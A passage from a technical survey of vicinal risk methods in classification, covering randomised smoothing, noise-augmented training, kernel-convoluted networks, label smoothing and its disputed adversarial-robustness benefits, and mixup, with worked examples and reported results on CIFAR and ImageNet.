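| Joint density of class k | Data and labels | Density of class k at x after label assignment |
| Labelling function for class k | Labels only | Average probability of class k over the vicinity of x |
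| Class indicator, which is 1 where the classifier returns k and 0 elsewhere | Classifier only | Probability that the classifier returns k for a noisy copy of x |

Randomised smoothing convolves the class indicators. Pal and Sulam (2023) show in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that, for two classes and symmetric noise, the smoothed classifier is the convolved indicator thresholded at one half. The base classifier's confidence does not affect the result, which depends only on how that classifier divides the input space into class regions, as Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*.

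A second paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), bounds how fast μ_k, the convolved indicator of class k, can change. When the input moves, μ_k changes by at most 1 minus the overlap between the old and new vicinities. With a box of width 0.5, a move of 0.05 leaves an overlap of 90%, so μ_k changes by at most 0.1. If μ_k is 0.9, the input must move at least 0.2 before μ_k falls to 0.5. The base classifier has no such bound, because its indicators jump between 0 and 1.

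If labels are certain and the classifier is perfect, its class indicators equal the labelling function, so convolving either gives the same result. With uncertain labels, the results differ. For example, if class k has probability 0.6 everywhere, the convolved labelling function for k is 0.6 everywhere, but the Bayes classifier always returns k, so its convolved indicator for k is 1.

### How data density changes the labels

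After label assignment, the probability of class k at x is

q(k | x) = (p_k * v)(x) / (p * v)(x) = ∫ p(k | u) p(u) v(x − u) du / ∫ p(u) v(x − u) du.

This is a weighted average of the labelling function, in which u has weight p(u) v(x − u). If the input density p is constant over the vicinity, p cancels and q(k | x) equals the convolved labelling function. Otherwise, points where the input density is higher get more weight. For a finite training set, only the convolved distribution is available, because the labelling function is undefined between the examples.

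Suppose class B occupies a strip from 0 to 0.2 on a line, class A occupies the rest, and the kernel is a box of half-width 0.25. The vicinity of x = 0.1 runs from −0.15 to 0.35, so it has width 0.5 and contains the whole strip. The convolved labelling function therefore gives B a probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at that point. No other vicinity contains more of the strip, so A is more probable everywhere, even inside the strip.

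Now suppose the data are three times denser on the strip than elsewhere. At x = 0.1, class B has a weight of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and class A a weight of 0.3. The convolved distribution gives B a probability of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so B remains the more probable class on the strip.

| Density on the strip relative to elsewhere | Probability of B at 0.1 in D * v | Where B is the more probable class |
|---|---|---|
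| 1 | 0.40 | Nowhere |
| 2 | 0.57 | −0.083 to 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.125 to 0.325 |
| 9 | 0.86 | −0.2 to 0.4 |

In this example the strip either disappears or grows. The two classes tie at a density ratio of 1.5, and just above this ratio B's region is already 0.3 wide, compared with 0.2 in the original data.

When the same box smooths a perfect classifier, the density of the data makes no difference. The convolved indicator of B never exceeds 0.4, so the smoothed classifier never returns B, even if nearly all the data lie in the strip. Noise-augmented training can prevent this. At a density ratio of 3, the best classifier for the noisy data returns B from −0.125 to 0.325. This region is wide enough that smoothing with the same box does not move its edges.

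Local differences in class weight can also move a boundary a long way. Mohapatra and colleagues study data in which one class lies between two groups of the other. In a simple example, class A has half of the total probability, all at 0, while class B has 0.45 at −1 and 0.05 at 10. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the distant group has almost no influence near −1, so A outweighs B there by 0.5 to 0.45. The boundary lies at about −0.5 − 0.105σ², and at σ = 2.2 it passes −1. The best classifier for the noisy data then misclassifies the group at −1, which is 90% of class B, although the two classes are equally common overall. For Gaussian clusters, Mohapatra and colleagues prove that one class's region grows in proportion to σ² if the distant group is far enough away.

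### Noise before and after observation

Pal and Sulam derive the convolved labelling function as the class probabilities for noisy data by averaging over the noise with weights v(t). This treats the noise as independent of the noisy input, but it is independent only of the original input. For example, a noisy input just outside a dense region probably came from inside it, so its noise probably points out of the region. Their formula is therefore correct only where the input density is constant over the vicinity. On the strip with a density ratio of 3, it would give B a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.67. Their theorems about noise-augmented training concern a classifier that thresholds the convolved labelling function, so they apply to real training only as far as the density is locally constant.

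Statisticians call the two situations classical and Berkson measurement error. With classical error, the observed value is the true value plus independent noise, as with an imprecise thermometer. With Berkson error, the true value is the observed value plus independent noise, as when an oven's temperature varies around its dial setting. Wang (2004), in *Estimation of nonlinear models with Berkson measurement errors*, describes the two structures as fundamentally different. Under Berkson error, the average response at an observed value is a convolution of the true response curve. Correcting for Berkson error is therefore akin to convolution, as *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) notes, whereas correcting for classical error requires deconvolution.

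Noise-augmented training has the classical structure, because the network receives the noisy input while the label belongs to the original one. Randomised smoothing has the Berkson structure, because the noise is added to a known query. The same Gaussian noise therefore produces different averages in training and in prediction, unless the input density is locally constant.

### Where the identity stops

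The identity covers every quantity that is linear in the class indicators. For instance, the accuracy of a classifier on D * v is the sum over classes of ∫ μ_k(x) p_k(x) dx. The identity also covers losses that assign a fixed penalty to each kind of mistake, such as a larger penalty for deleting a genuine email than for letting spam through. It fails when a nonlinear operation follows the averaging.

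A maximum is one such operation. With uniform density on the line, convolving the two class probabilities and then taking the larger one gives 0.6 at x = 0.1. Taking the larger one first gives 1 at every point, and convolving that still gives 1. Zhang and Sun prove that, in general, the maximum of several averages never exceeds the average of the maximum. The smoothed classifier also takes a maximum, because it returns the class with the largest μ_k. The perfect classifier misclassifies 60% of the noisy copies of inputs on the strip, but its smoothed version misclassifies every input there.

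Thresholds also make the order of operations matter. Two convolutions in a row are equivalent to one convolution with a wider kernel. Noise-augmented training followed by smoothing is different, because the trained classifier outputs a class, which applies a threshold between the two. Pal and Sulam illustrate the effect with two intervals of one class separated by a narrow gap. Suppose class B occupies 0 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.7, class A occupies the rest, and the data have uniform density. A smoothing box of half-width 0.65 contains at most 0.6/1.3, or 46%, of class B, so smoothing a perfect classifier eliminates B. If the classifier is first trained with noise of half-width 0.2, it fills the gap and returns B from 0 to 0.7. B's maximum share of the smoothing box then rises to 54%, so smoothing no longer eliminates B. Without the threshold in between, B's share would still be at most 46%.

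Robust accuracy is stricter because it requires every neighbour to receive the right class. Zhang and Sun write this condition as the floor of the convolved indicator. This floor is 1 if μ_k is 1 and 0 otherwise. If a classifier is right on exactly 99% of every vicinity, its accuracy on D * v is 99% and its robust accuracy is zero. For probabilistic robustness, which allows up to a fraction κ of the vicinity to receive a different prediction, they replace the floor with a step at 1 − κ, which is also nonlinear.

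Taking the floor never increases a value, so robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on D * v. The identity establishes only this inequality, not Zhang and Sun's stronger claim that training for certified robustness targets D * v, because their proof rearranges the convolution without accounting for the floor.

The identity holds for any loss function as a whole, including cross-entropy, but the average cannot move inside the logarithm.

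### Kernel-convoluted models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, place the average inside the loss deliberately. They replace the network's score f with

f^K(x) = ∫ f(x − u) K(u) du,

where K is a vicinity kernel with bandwidth h, and train the network on the loss of f^K. For two classes, the prediction is the sign of f^K(x). In their experiments K is Gaussian, so h is the standard deviation of the noise.

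Averaging scores can give a different class from the majority vote used in randomised smoothing. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of an input have a score of −1 and 40% a score of 5. The average score is 1.4, so the kernel-convoluted model returns the positive class, while a majority vote returns the negative class.

During training, the average of f over N noisy copies approximates the integral. Kim and colleagues point out that even one copy gives an unbiased estimate of f^K(x). The loss computed from that estimate can still be biased, however. Suppose the target is 1 and two equally likely noisy copies have scores of 0 and 2. Under the squared loss, the averaged score has a loss of 0, but each copy alone has a loss of 1. With N = 1, the method minimises the average loss over noisy copies, which is the vicinal risk, so it amounts to noise-augmented training.

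The theory bounds the excess risk, the amount by which the trained model's expected loss exceeds that of the best function in the original, unconvolved class. For a loss between 0 and B whose slope is at most L, and under smoothness conditions on f, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − η:

excess risk ≤ 4L·C + 6B√(log(4/η)/(2n)) + O(h).

Here C is the Rademacher complexity of the class of convolved functions, measured on the n training inputs. The last term is the error introduced by replacing functions with blurred versions of themselves. With B = 1, η = 5% and 50,000 examples, the middle term is about 0.04.

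For networks with limited weights and a symmetric kernel, Kim and colleagues show that C is at most 1 + 3ch/b times a known bound for the original class, where c depends on the shape of the kernel and b is the maximum length of an input. Both this factor and the last term of the excess risk bound grow with h, so the guarantee is tightest with no smoothing. The guarantee shows that a narrow kernel does little harm, but not that convolution improves generalisation.

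Kim and colleagues also combine the method with mixup, which adds a term to the bound proportional to the weight of the second input in each blend. The combined bound matches the rate for the original class if this weight and h both shrink faster than 1/√n. Their experiments don't meet this condition, because the second input's weight is uniform between 0 and 0.5 and averages 0.25 however large the training set is.

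The experiments used a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Each figure is the median test accuracy over the last ten passes through the training data. The rows with a kernel show the best of several settings, which may slightly overstate their accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 95.01% | 74.44% |
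| Kernel-convoluted | 95.06% | 75.34% |
| Mixup | 96.11% | 78.47% |
| Mixup and kernel-convoluted | 96.39% | 79.12% |

On its own, the kernel added five correct images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 90 on CIFAR-100, while mixup alone added 110 and 403. The best bandwidth was always 0.01. Three of the four best settings with a kernel had N = 1, and the fourth, which combined the kernel with mixup on CIFAR-10, had N = 5. Most of the reported gains therefore come from training with slight noise rather than from averaging the output before computing the loss.

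Kim and colleagues then attacked the networks trained with mixup, with and without the kernel. They used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel value once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that increases the loss, and an iterative version that took ten steps. The largest permitted change per pixel was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Unlike a black-box attacker, a white-box attacker can compute gradients of the network under attack.

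| Attack | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-10, with kernel | CIFAR-100, mixup | CIFAR-100, with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 75.63% | 78.24% | 38.79% | 39.65% |
| White-box, ten steps | 51.82% | 56.07% | 22.99% | 25.17% |
| Black-box, one step | 85.31% | 85.79% | 63.62% | 63.79% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 88.87% | 89.11% | 67.97% | 68.06% |

The kernel helped in every comparison, by up to 4.25 percentage points against white-box attacks but by less than half a point against black-box attacks. Increasing the white-box attack from one step to ten lowered the CIFAR-10 results by more than 20 points, with or without the kernel, so a stronger attack might lower them further.

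## Label smoothing

A one-hot vector represents an ordinary label, with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. Label smoothing makes this vector less certain, and *MaxSup* (2025) gives the standard definition. With K classes and a smoothing factor α between 0 and 1, the target for class k becomes

s_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K,

where y_k is the one-hot value. The new target is a mixture of the one-hot label and the uniform distribution. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and every other class a target of 0.01. Some papers divide the removed probability among the other K − 1 classes only, so a factor of 0.09 in those papers means the same as α = 0.1 here.

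### A finite gap between the scores

A network computes a score, or logit, z_k for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_t, where t is the labelled class. This loss keeps falling as z_t rises above the other logits, so minimising it always pushes the gap wider.

With a smoothed label, the loss −Σ s_k log p_k is smallest when p_k = s_k for every class. Since p_t/p_k = exp(z_t − z_k), the optimal gap is finite:

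z_t − z_k = log((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)).

For α = 0.1 and K = 10 this is log 91, or about 4.5. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same result by writing the loss in terms of the gaps M_k = z_t − z_k:

(α/K) Σ M_k + log(1 + Σ exp(−M_k)),

where both sums run over the wrong classes. The second term is the ordinary loss, which rewards large gaps. The first term charges α/K for each unit of gap, and the optimum is where the two balance. Fu and colleagues also measured the approximate range of the logits in trained networks, and its width is close to the predicted gap for ten classes.

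| α | Target for the labelled class | Optimal gap | Width of the measured range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Infinite | 20 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

### A neighbourhood in label space

The neighbourhood in the vicinal risk can consist of other labels instead of nearby inputs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples*, use this to prove that label smoothing is a form of vicinal risk minimisation. They keep the input xᵢ fixed, give its own label a probability of 1 − ε, and give each other label ε/(K − 1). The vicinal risk is then

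(1/n) Σᵢ [(1 − ε) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (ε/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠yᵢ} ℓ(f(xᵢ), j)].

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so a weighted average of losses for different labels equals the loss for the averaged label. This averaged label is the smoothed label, which completes the proof. Guo and colleagues believed they were the first to report the connection, but Cheng, Chen and colleagues had listed label smoothing as a special case of a broader vicinal framework a year earlier, without a proof, in *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020).

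Despite this shared form, label smoothing and convolution over inputs have different effects. Label smoothing changes the probability of class k at x to (1 − α) p(k | x) + α/K, which does not depend on the labels or density of neighbouring inputs. For every α below 1, label smoothing preserves the order of the class probabilities, so the Bayes classifier stays the same. Convolution can reverse the order, as when a box kernel eliminated class B from its narrow strip in the earlier example. In that example, label smoothing with α = 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.75 on the strip and 0.25 elsewhere, so both boundaries stay in place.

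Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, show that in linear least squares with labels −1 and 1, label smoothing multiplies the weights and the intercept by 1 − α. This leaves the sign of the output, and so every prediction, unchanged. Gaussian noise on the inputs instead adds a ridge penalty, which can rotate the decision boundary. Except in degenerate cases, combining the two gives solutions that neither method can produce alone.

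Label smoothing can still improve a neural network's accuracy by changing how the network fits a finite training set. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the test error of an 18-layer network from 6.13% to 5.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.97% to 24.85% on CIFAR-100.

### Calibration and selective prediction

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs for which it reports 80% confidence. Networks trained on one-hot labels tend to be overconfident, and label smoothing counteracts this by training them on less confident targets. The right amount of smoothing depends on the task. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that fits its targets reports 91% confidence, which is too low if it is right 99% of the time and too high if it is right 80% of the time.

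Several recent variants therefore drop the uniform rule. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, argue that uniform smoothing corrects only overconfidence, although networks are underconfident on some training examples. Their method estimates the network's confidence in each example from the size of its internal feature vector, and adjusts the smoothing in either direction. They report lower calibration error with no loss of accuracy. Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2025), in *Label Smoothing++*, object that uniform smoothing treats all wrong classes equally, as if a cat were as similar to a truck as to a dog. They fix the target for the labelled class and let the network learn how to divide the remaining probability among the other classes.

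In language models, the classes are the possible next tokens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) links poor calibration after fine-tuning to a loss of diversity in the learned features, and its analysis suggests that label smoothing helps by encouraging more diverse features.

Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tests a related method on CIFAR-100 with random errors in the training labels. With 40% label noise, the method reduced the calibration error of a 50-layer network from 15.96% to 9.66%, but it also reduced accuracy from 61.01% to 56.95%. It improved calibration in all four combinations of network and noise level, but improved accuracy in only one.

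Selective prediction, where a classifier abstains on inputs it is unsure about, depends on ranking inputs correctly by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out that rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order cannot improve the ranking. For a perfectly fitted model, label smoothing is such a rescaling, because it turns a top probability of p into (1 − α)p + α/K. Any effect of label smoothing on selective prediction must therefore arise because real networks are imperfectly fitted.

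### More smoothing where classes overlap

Structural label smoothing varies the smoothing factor with the local overlap between classes. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020), in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*, start from the observation that smoothing has the same average effect as flipping each label to a random wrong class with probability a = α(K − 1)/K. If the Bayes error at a point is r, flipping raises it by

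a |1 − rK/(K − 1)|.

Uniform smoothing distorts the data most where the labels were most certain. With two classes and a = 0.1, it raises the error from 0 to 10% where the classes do not overlap, but only from 40% to 42% where they overlap heavily.

Li and colleagues divide the training data into clusters and choose a flipping probability a_c for each. With w_c for the share of the data in cluster c, and b_c for the value of |1 − rK/(K − 1)| there, they minimise

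Σ w_c (a_c − a)² + β Σ w_c a_c b_c,

while keeping the average of a_c equal to a. The first term discourages large differences between clusters, and the second penalises the added Bayes error. The solution is a_c = a + (β/2)(b̄ − b_c), where b̄ is the average of b_c. For example, take two equally large clusters in a two-class problem, with Bayes errors of 0 and 30%. At a = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the flipping probabilities are 0.07 and 0.13.

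The Bayes error of a cluster is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound on it by connecting the cluster's points with the shortest possible tree and counting the edges that join different classes. It first compresses each image to 256 numbers.

The table gives test errors for a small image network with batch normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising training. SVHN is a data set of house-number digits. Each error is the average of five runs at the best of three average smoothing levels.

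| Labels | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 4.28% | 12.34% | 37.83% |
| Uniform smoothing | 4.01% | 12.49% | 37.77% |
| Structural smoothing | 3.97% | 12.23% | 37.24% |

Structural smoothing's gains over uniform smoothing are small, and on CIFAR-100 the standard deviation between runs is as large as the gain. Li and colleagues also kept the value of β that did best in a first run, which favours the structural version. Without batch normalisation, structural smoothing did worse than uniform smoothing in one of nine comparisons, with an error of 56.85% against 55.09% on CIFAR-100.

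A control experiment on artificial data gives better evidence that the location of the smoothing matters. At an average flipping probability of 0.3, the test error was 25.67% with uniform smoothing and between 24.55% and 24.97% with structural smoothing. Reversing the order, so that the clusters with the least overlap got the most smoothing, raised the error to between 25.44% and 26.03%. None of these settings changes the best possible classifier, so the added Bayes error cannot directly explain these differences, which must come from how the network learns from a limited sample.

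### Adversarial and learned labels

Training can use the label that most increases the loss, within a set limit, instead of spreading probability evenly. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, let up to α of the probability move away from the labelled class and solve for the worst case. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the worst case moves all of α to the class with the lowest logit. Finding that class requires no search, unlike the attack step in adversarial training.

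Adversarial labelling of perturbed samples (ALPS), the method of Guo and colleagues, uses the same closed form on inputs that have moved a little way towards another training input, as in mixup. Its objective is to minimise the average over pairs of examples and blending weights λ of

max ℓ(f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), y), subject to ‖y − yᵢ‖₁ ≤ ε.

The maximum is reached by moving ε/2 of the probability from the labelled class to the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. If the network could fit each input separately, training would produce the same outputs as uniform smoothing, because each step raises the lowest wrong class and the wrong classes end up equally likely. Any advantage over uniform smoothing therefore comes from the path of training or from limits on what the network can fit.

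Guo and colleagues tested ALPS on clean images and on images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and then moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original. They used ten steps and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows error rates for an 18-layer network.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
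|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 6.13% | 58.33% | 25.97% | 83.03% |
| Label smoothing | 5.66% | 42.78% | 24.85% | 79.65% |
| Mixup | 4.22% | 71.02% | 22.07% | 88.80% |
| ALPS | 4.15% | 44.55% | 21.75% | 68.34% |

ALPS was about as accurate as mixup on clean images and much more accurate under attack, although plain label smoothing did slightly better than ALPS against PGD on CIFAR-10. The attack was mild, since the undefended network still classified 42% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

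SPROUT, the method of Cheng and colleagues, learns the label distribution during training. It draws each label from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors, with parameters (1 − α)y + αβ. The vector β has one entry per class and is the same for all examples. Training solves

min over θ, max over β of Σ L(x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ, β; θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, and x̃ᵢ and ỹᵢ are the modified input and label. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and β to increase it. SPROUT also adds Gaussian noise to the inputs and applies mixup. Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.01, but their pseudocode swaps the weights on y and β, which leaves the actual amount of smoothing unclear.

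On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, SPROUT had an accuracy of 62.24% with the VGG-16 network and 66.23% with a wider network. Adversarial training reached 36.63% and 45.91%, and took about five times as long.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label smoothing | 15.36% | 5.12% |
| Learned labels | 29.64% | 9.77% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
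| Learned labels and noise | 55.27% | 53.79% |
| SPROUT (with mixup) | 62.24% | 58.93% |

When the attack took more steps, accuracy fell by two thirds with learned labels alone but by only 1.5 percentage points when learned labels were combined with noise.

### The dispute over robustness

Goibert and Dohmatob reported that label smoothing improves robustness in general. They tested uniform smoothing, the adversarial version and two others on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with networks ranging from linear models to an 18-layer network. Four white-box attacks, including one-step and iterative gradient attacks, were less successful against the smoothed networks than against ordinary ones. The smoothed networks were also competitive with adversarial training that used a three-step attack. They concede in a footnote that more iterations of one attack would have broken the networks in two set-ups.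 With a small network on CIFAR-10, no defence exceeded 16% accuracy against a one-step attack of size 0.05, where random guessing gives 10%.

Their explanation was that label smoothing penalises large logit gaps and makes the network less confident. A linear approximation from Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, shows why this isn't sufficient. The smallest l∞ change that turns class y into class k is roughly

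(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁.

Label smoothing reduces the numerator, which by itself makes an attack easier. Robustness improves only if the denominator, the difference between the gradients, shrinks by a larger factor. In the least-squares example, both are multiplied by 1 − α, so the distance to the boundary does not change.

Shafahi and colleagues found that the extra reduction required Gaussian noise. On MNIST, they used 40-step PGD with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Accuracy under this attack was 0% with label smoothing alone, about 12% with noise alone, 77% with both, and 93% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, one network trained with smoothing and noise had 53.93% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for adversarial training. But when the attack maximised the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy, the same network had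 40.68% accuracy, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training. They also tested logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly. The accuracy of one network trained with logit squeezing and noise fell from 52.30% to 40.94% when the attack took 1,000 steps instead of 20.

Fu and colleagues then examined label smoothing without noise. They trained a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the value that did best against 20-step PGD, and allowed changes of up to 8/255. They compared it with standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

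| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD with 18 restarts and varying target classes | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| PGD, 100 steps of automatic size | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| PGD from 20 diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |
| PGD transferred from an undefended network | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |

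The robust accuracy of the smoothed network is therefore at most 0.15%. The transferred attack built its adversarial examples on another network, without access to the smoothed one, yet it worked far better than running PGD on the smoothed network itself. The smoothed network still had adversarial examples, but its gradients led PGD away from them.

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) provides further evidence against the logit-gap explanation. Negative smoothing, which sets α below zero and so encourages larger gaps, reduced the success of untargeted attacks even more than positive smoothing in almost every case. Small gaps therefore cannot be the general reason attacks fail. Extreme gaps in either direction may make the gradients less useful to an attacker.

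The case for combining label smoothing with noise is stronger than the case for label smoothing alone. SPROUT kept 86% to 89% accuracy on examples transferred from undefended networks, whereas the accuracy of plain label smoothing fell sharply in the comparable test by Fu and colleagues. But Cheng and colleagues did not attack SPROUT from the diversified starting points that were most effective against plain smoothing, so their figures may still overstate its robust accuracy.

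### Smoothed labels in adversarial training

Label smoothing can also supplement adversarial training, where the usual problem is robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training set while it falls on the test set. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a common remedy: replacing part of the one-hot label with the output of a teacher network. These targets depend on the input and preserve similarities between classes. According to the paper, such methods work but lack a unified explanation.

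Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute much of the overfitting to hard examples, which may be unusual members of their class or have wrong labels. Adversarial changes make these examples harder still but leave easy examples easy. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack on the 10,000 hardest training examples began to rise after a cut in the learning rate, and test accuracy under attack then fell rapidly. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 didn't change. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network was memorising the hard examples. Removing those examples improved robustness, but the right cut-off is difficult to find, so their method instead smooths each label in proportion to the example's difficulty.

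In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), label smoothing lowered robust accuracy when applied to extra images that a classifier had labelled, even though it should have reduced the damage from wrong labels. The drop had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

### Why label smoothing gives no certificate

A certificate requires a limit on how much the output can change when the input moves. If each logit gap could change by at most L per unit of distance, a gap of 4.5 would certify a radius of 4.5/L. Label smoothing sets a target for the gap at the training inputs but doesn't limit L. A network can match every smoothed label exactly and still change its prediction a tiny distance away, because label smoothing changes only the labels and adds no displaced inputs.

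Randomised smoothing can certify a network trained with label smoothing, but the guarantee comes from the noise added at prediction time. Random label flips can also produce certificates, but these protect against tampering with the training labels, not against changes to the input.

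## Mixup: training on blends of two examples

Label smoothing changes the targets and leaves the inputs in place, while noise-augmented training does the reverse. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes both. Each step draws two training examples at random, with one-hot labels, and a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on the blend

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

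Mixup draws the weight λ from Beta(α, α), where α sets the strength of mixing and is unrelated to the smoothing factor in the previous section. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When α is small, λ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly identical to one of the two examples, and as α tends to zero, mixup becomes empirical risk minimisation. As α grows, λ concentrates around one half.

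Suppose a two-pixel image of a cat has values (0.2, 0.8), an image of a dog has values (0.6, 0.4), and λ = 0.7. The blend is (0.32, 0.68), with a label of 70% cat and 30% dog. A network that assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog has a cross-entropy loss of 0.76 on this blend. The minimum loss is 0.61, which the network reaches when it assigns exactly 70% to cat.

### A neighbourhood made of other examples

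As a vicinal distribution, mixup replaces example i with

μ(x̃, ỹ | xᵢ, yᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ E_λ[δ(x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ)],

where δ is a point mass. This vicinity is a star of line segments from xᵢ to every other training input. A Gaussian vicinity has the same shape around every example and spreads in all directions. Mixup moves an input only towards other examples, but it can go all the way. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with three data points: a kernel smooths the function in a disc around each point, and mixup smooths it along the edges of the triangle.

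As in label smoothing, the loss for the mixed label is λ times the loss for yᵢ plus (1 − λ) times the loss for yⱼ. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) use this to rewrite mixup with unmixed labels. They keep the label yᵢ and draw λ from Beta(α + 1, α) instead of Beta(α, α). At α = 1, each input then moves a third of the way towards a random training input on average, and more than halfway in a quarter of cases.

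Mixup is therefore a kind of label assignment. For a fixed λ, it convolves two shrunken copies of the data distribution, one scaled by λ and the other by 1 − λ, so no fixed kernel v describes it.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested mixup's components separately on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Each figure below is the best result across two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the noise or smoothing levels they tried.

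| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 5.18% |
| Gaussian noise on inputs | 5.04% |
| Label smoothing | 5.02% |
| Blended inputs, label of the nearer example | 5.17% |
| Blended inputs with label smoothing | 4.98% |
| Mixup with one of the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98% |
| Mixup with a random partner | 4.24% |

Most of mixup's gain depends on both blending distant examples and mixing their labels in the same proportion as the inputs. If each blend instead takes the label of the nearer example, the improvement almost disappears.

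On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, mixup reduced the error of a 50-layer network from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. Larger networks and longer runs generally gained more, although *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that training can go on too long. Mixup raised the error of a small speech network from 10.3% to 11.3%.

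Mixup had its largest effect when training labels were wrong. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues randomised half of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the final test error was 44.6% without mixup and 12.7% with strong mixup (α = 32). The network trained without mixup had memorised over 99% of the corrupted labels, compared with only 14% for the mixup network.

### Shrunken data and correlated noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, show that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on altered data with added noise. Let θ be the larger of the two weights and θ̄ its mean. Each input and label first moves towards the average of the training set, to

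x̄ + θ̄(xᵢ − x̄) and ȳ + θ̄(yᵢ − ȳ),

and random perturbations with mean zero then act on both. At α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75. With ten equally common classes, the labelled class then has a target of 0.775 and every other class 0.025, which is uniform label smoothing with a factor of 0.25.

Mixup's perturbations are largest in the directions where the data vary most, and its input noise is correlated with its label noise. This correlation changes the penalty in a second-order expansion of the loss. Bishop showed that independent Gaussian noise penalises any slope. Mixup instead pulls the slope towards the value predicted from the covariance of inputs and labels.

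In the earlier regression example, with training points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), Gaussian noise flattened the best-fitting line. Every mixup blend of these two points lies on y = x, so mixup keeps the slope at 1. Carratino and colleagues prove that mixup never changes the solution of linear least squares.

Mixup does change the fit of logistic regression. In an example from Hanselle and colleagues, the positive class has a frequency of 1/4 at x = −1 and 3/4 at x = 1. A logistic curve can match both values, but the average mixup targets between them lie on a straight line, which the curve cannot match, so the best fit changes.

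The expansion is accurate only for small perturbations, and at α = 1 a blend can lie halfway between two images. Even so, Carratino and colleagues found that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss performed much like one trained with mixup, once they dropped a curvature term that made training unstable.

For the squared loss, Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid the expansion. They bound the loss on a blend by

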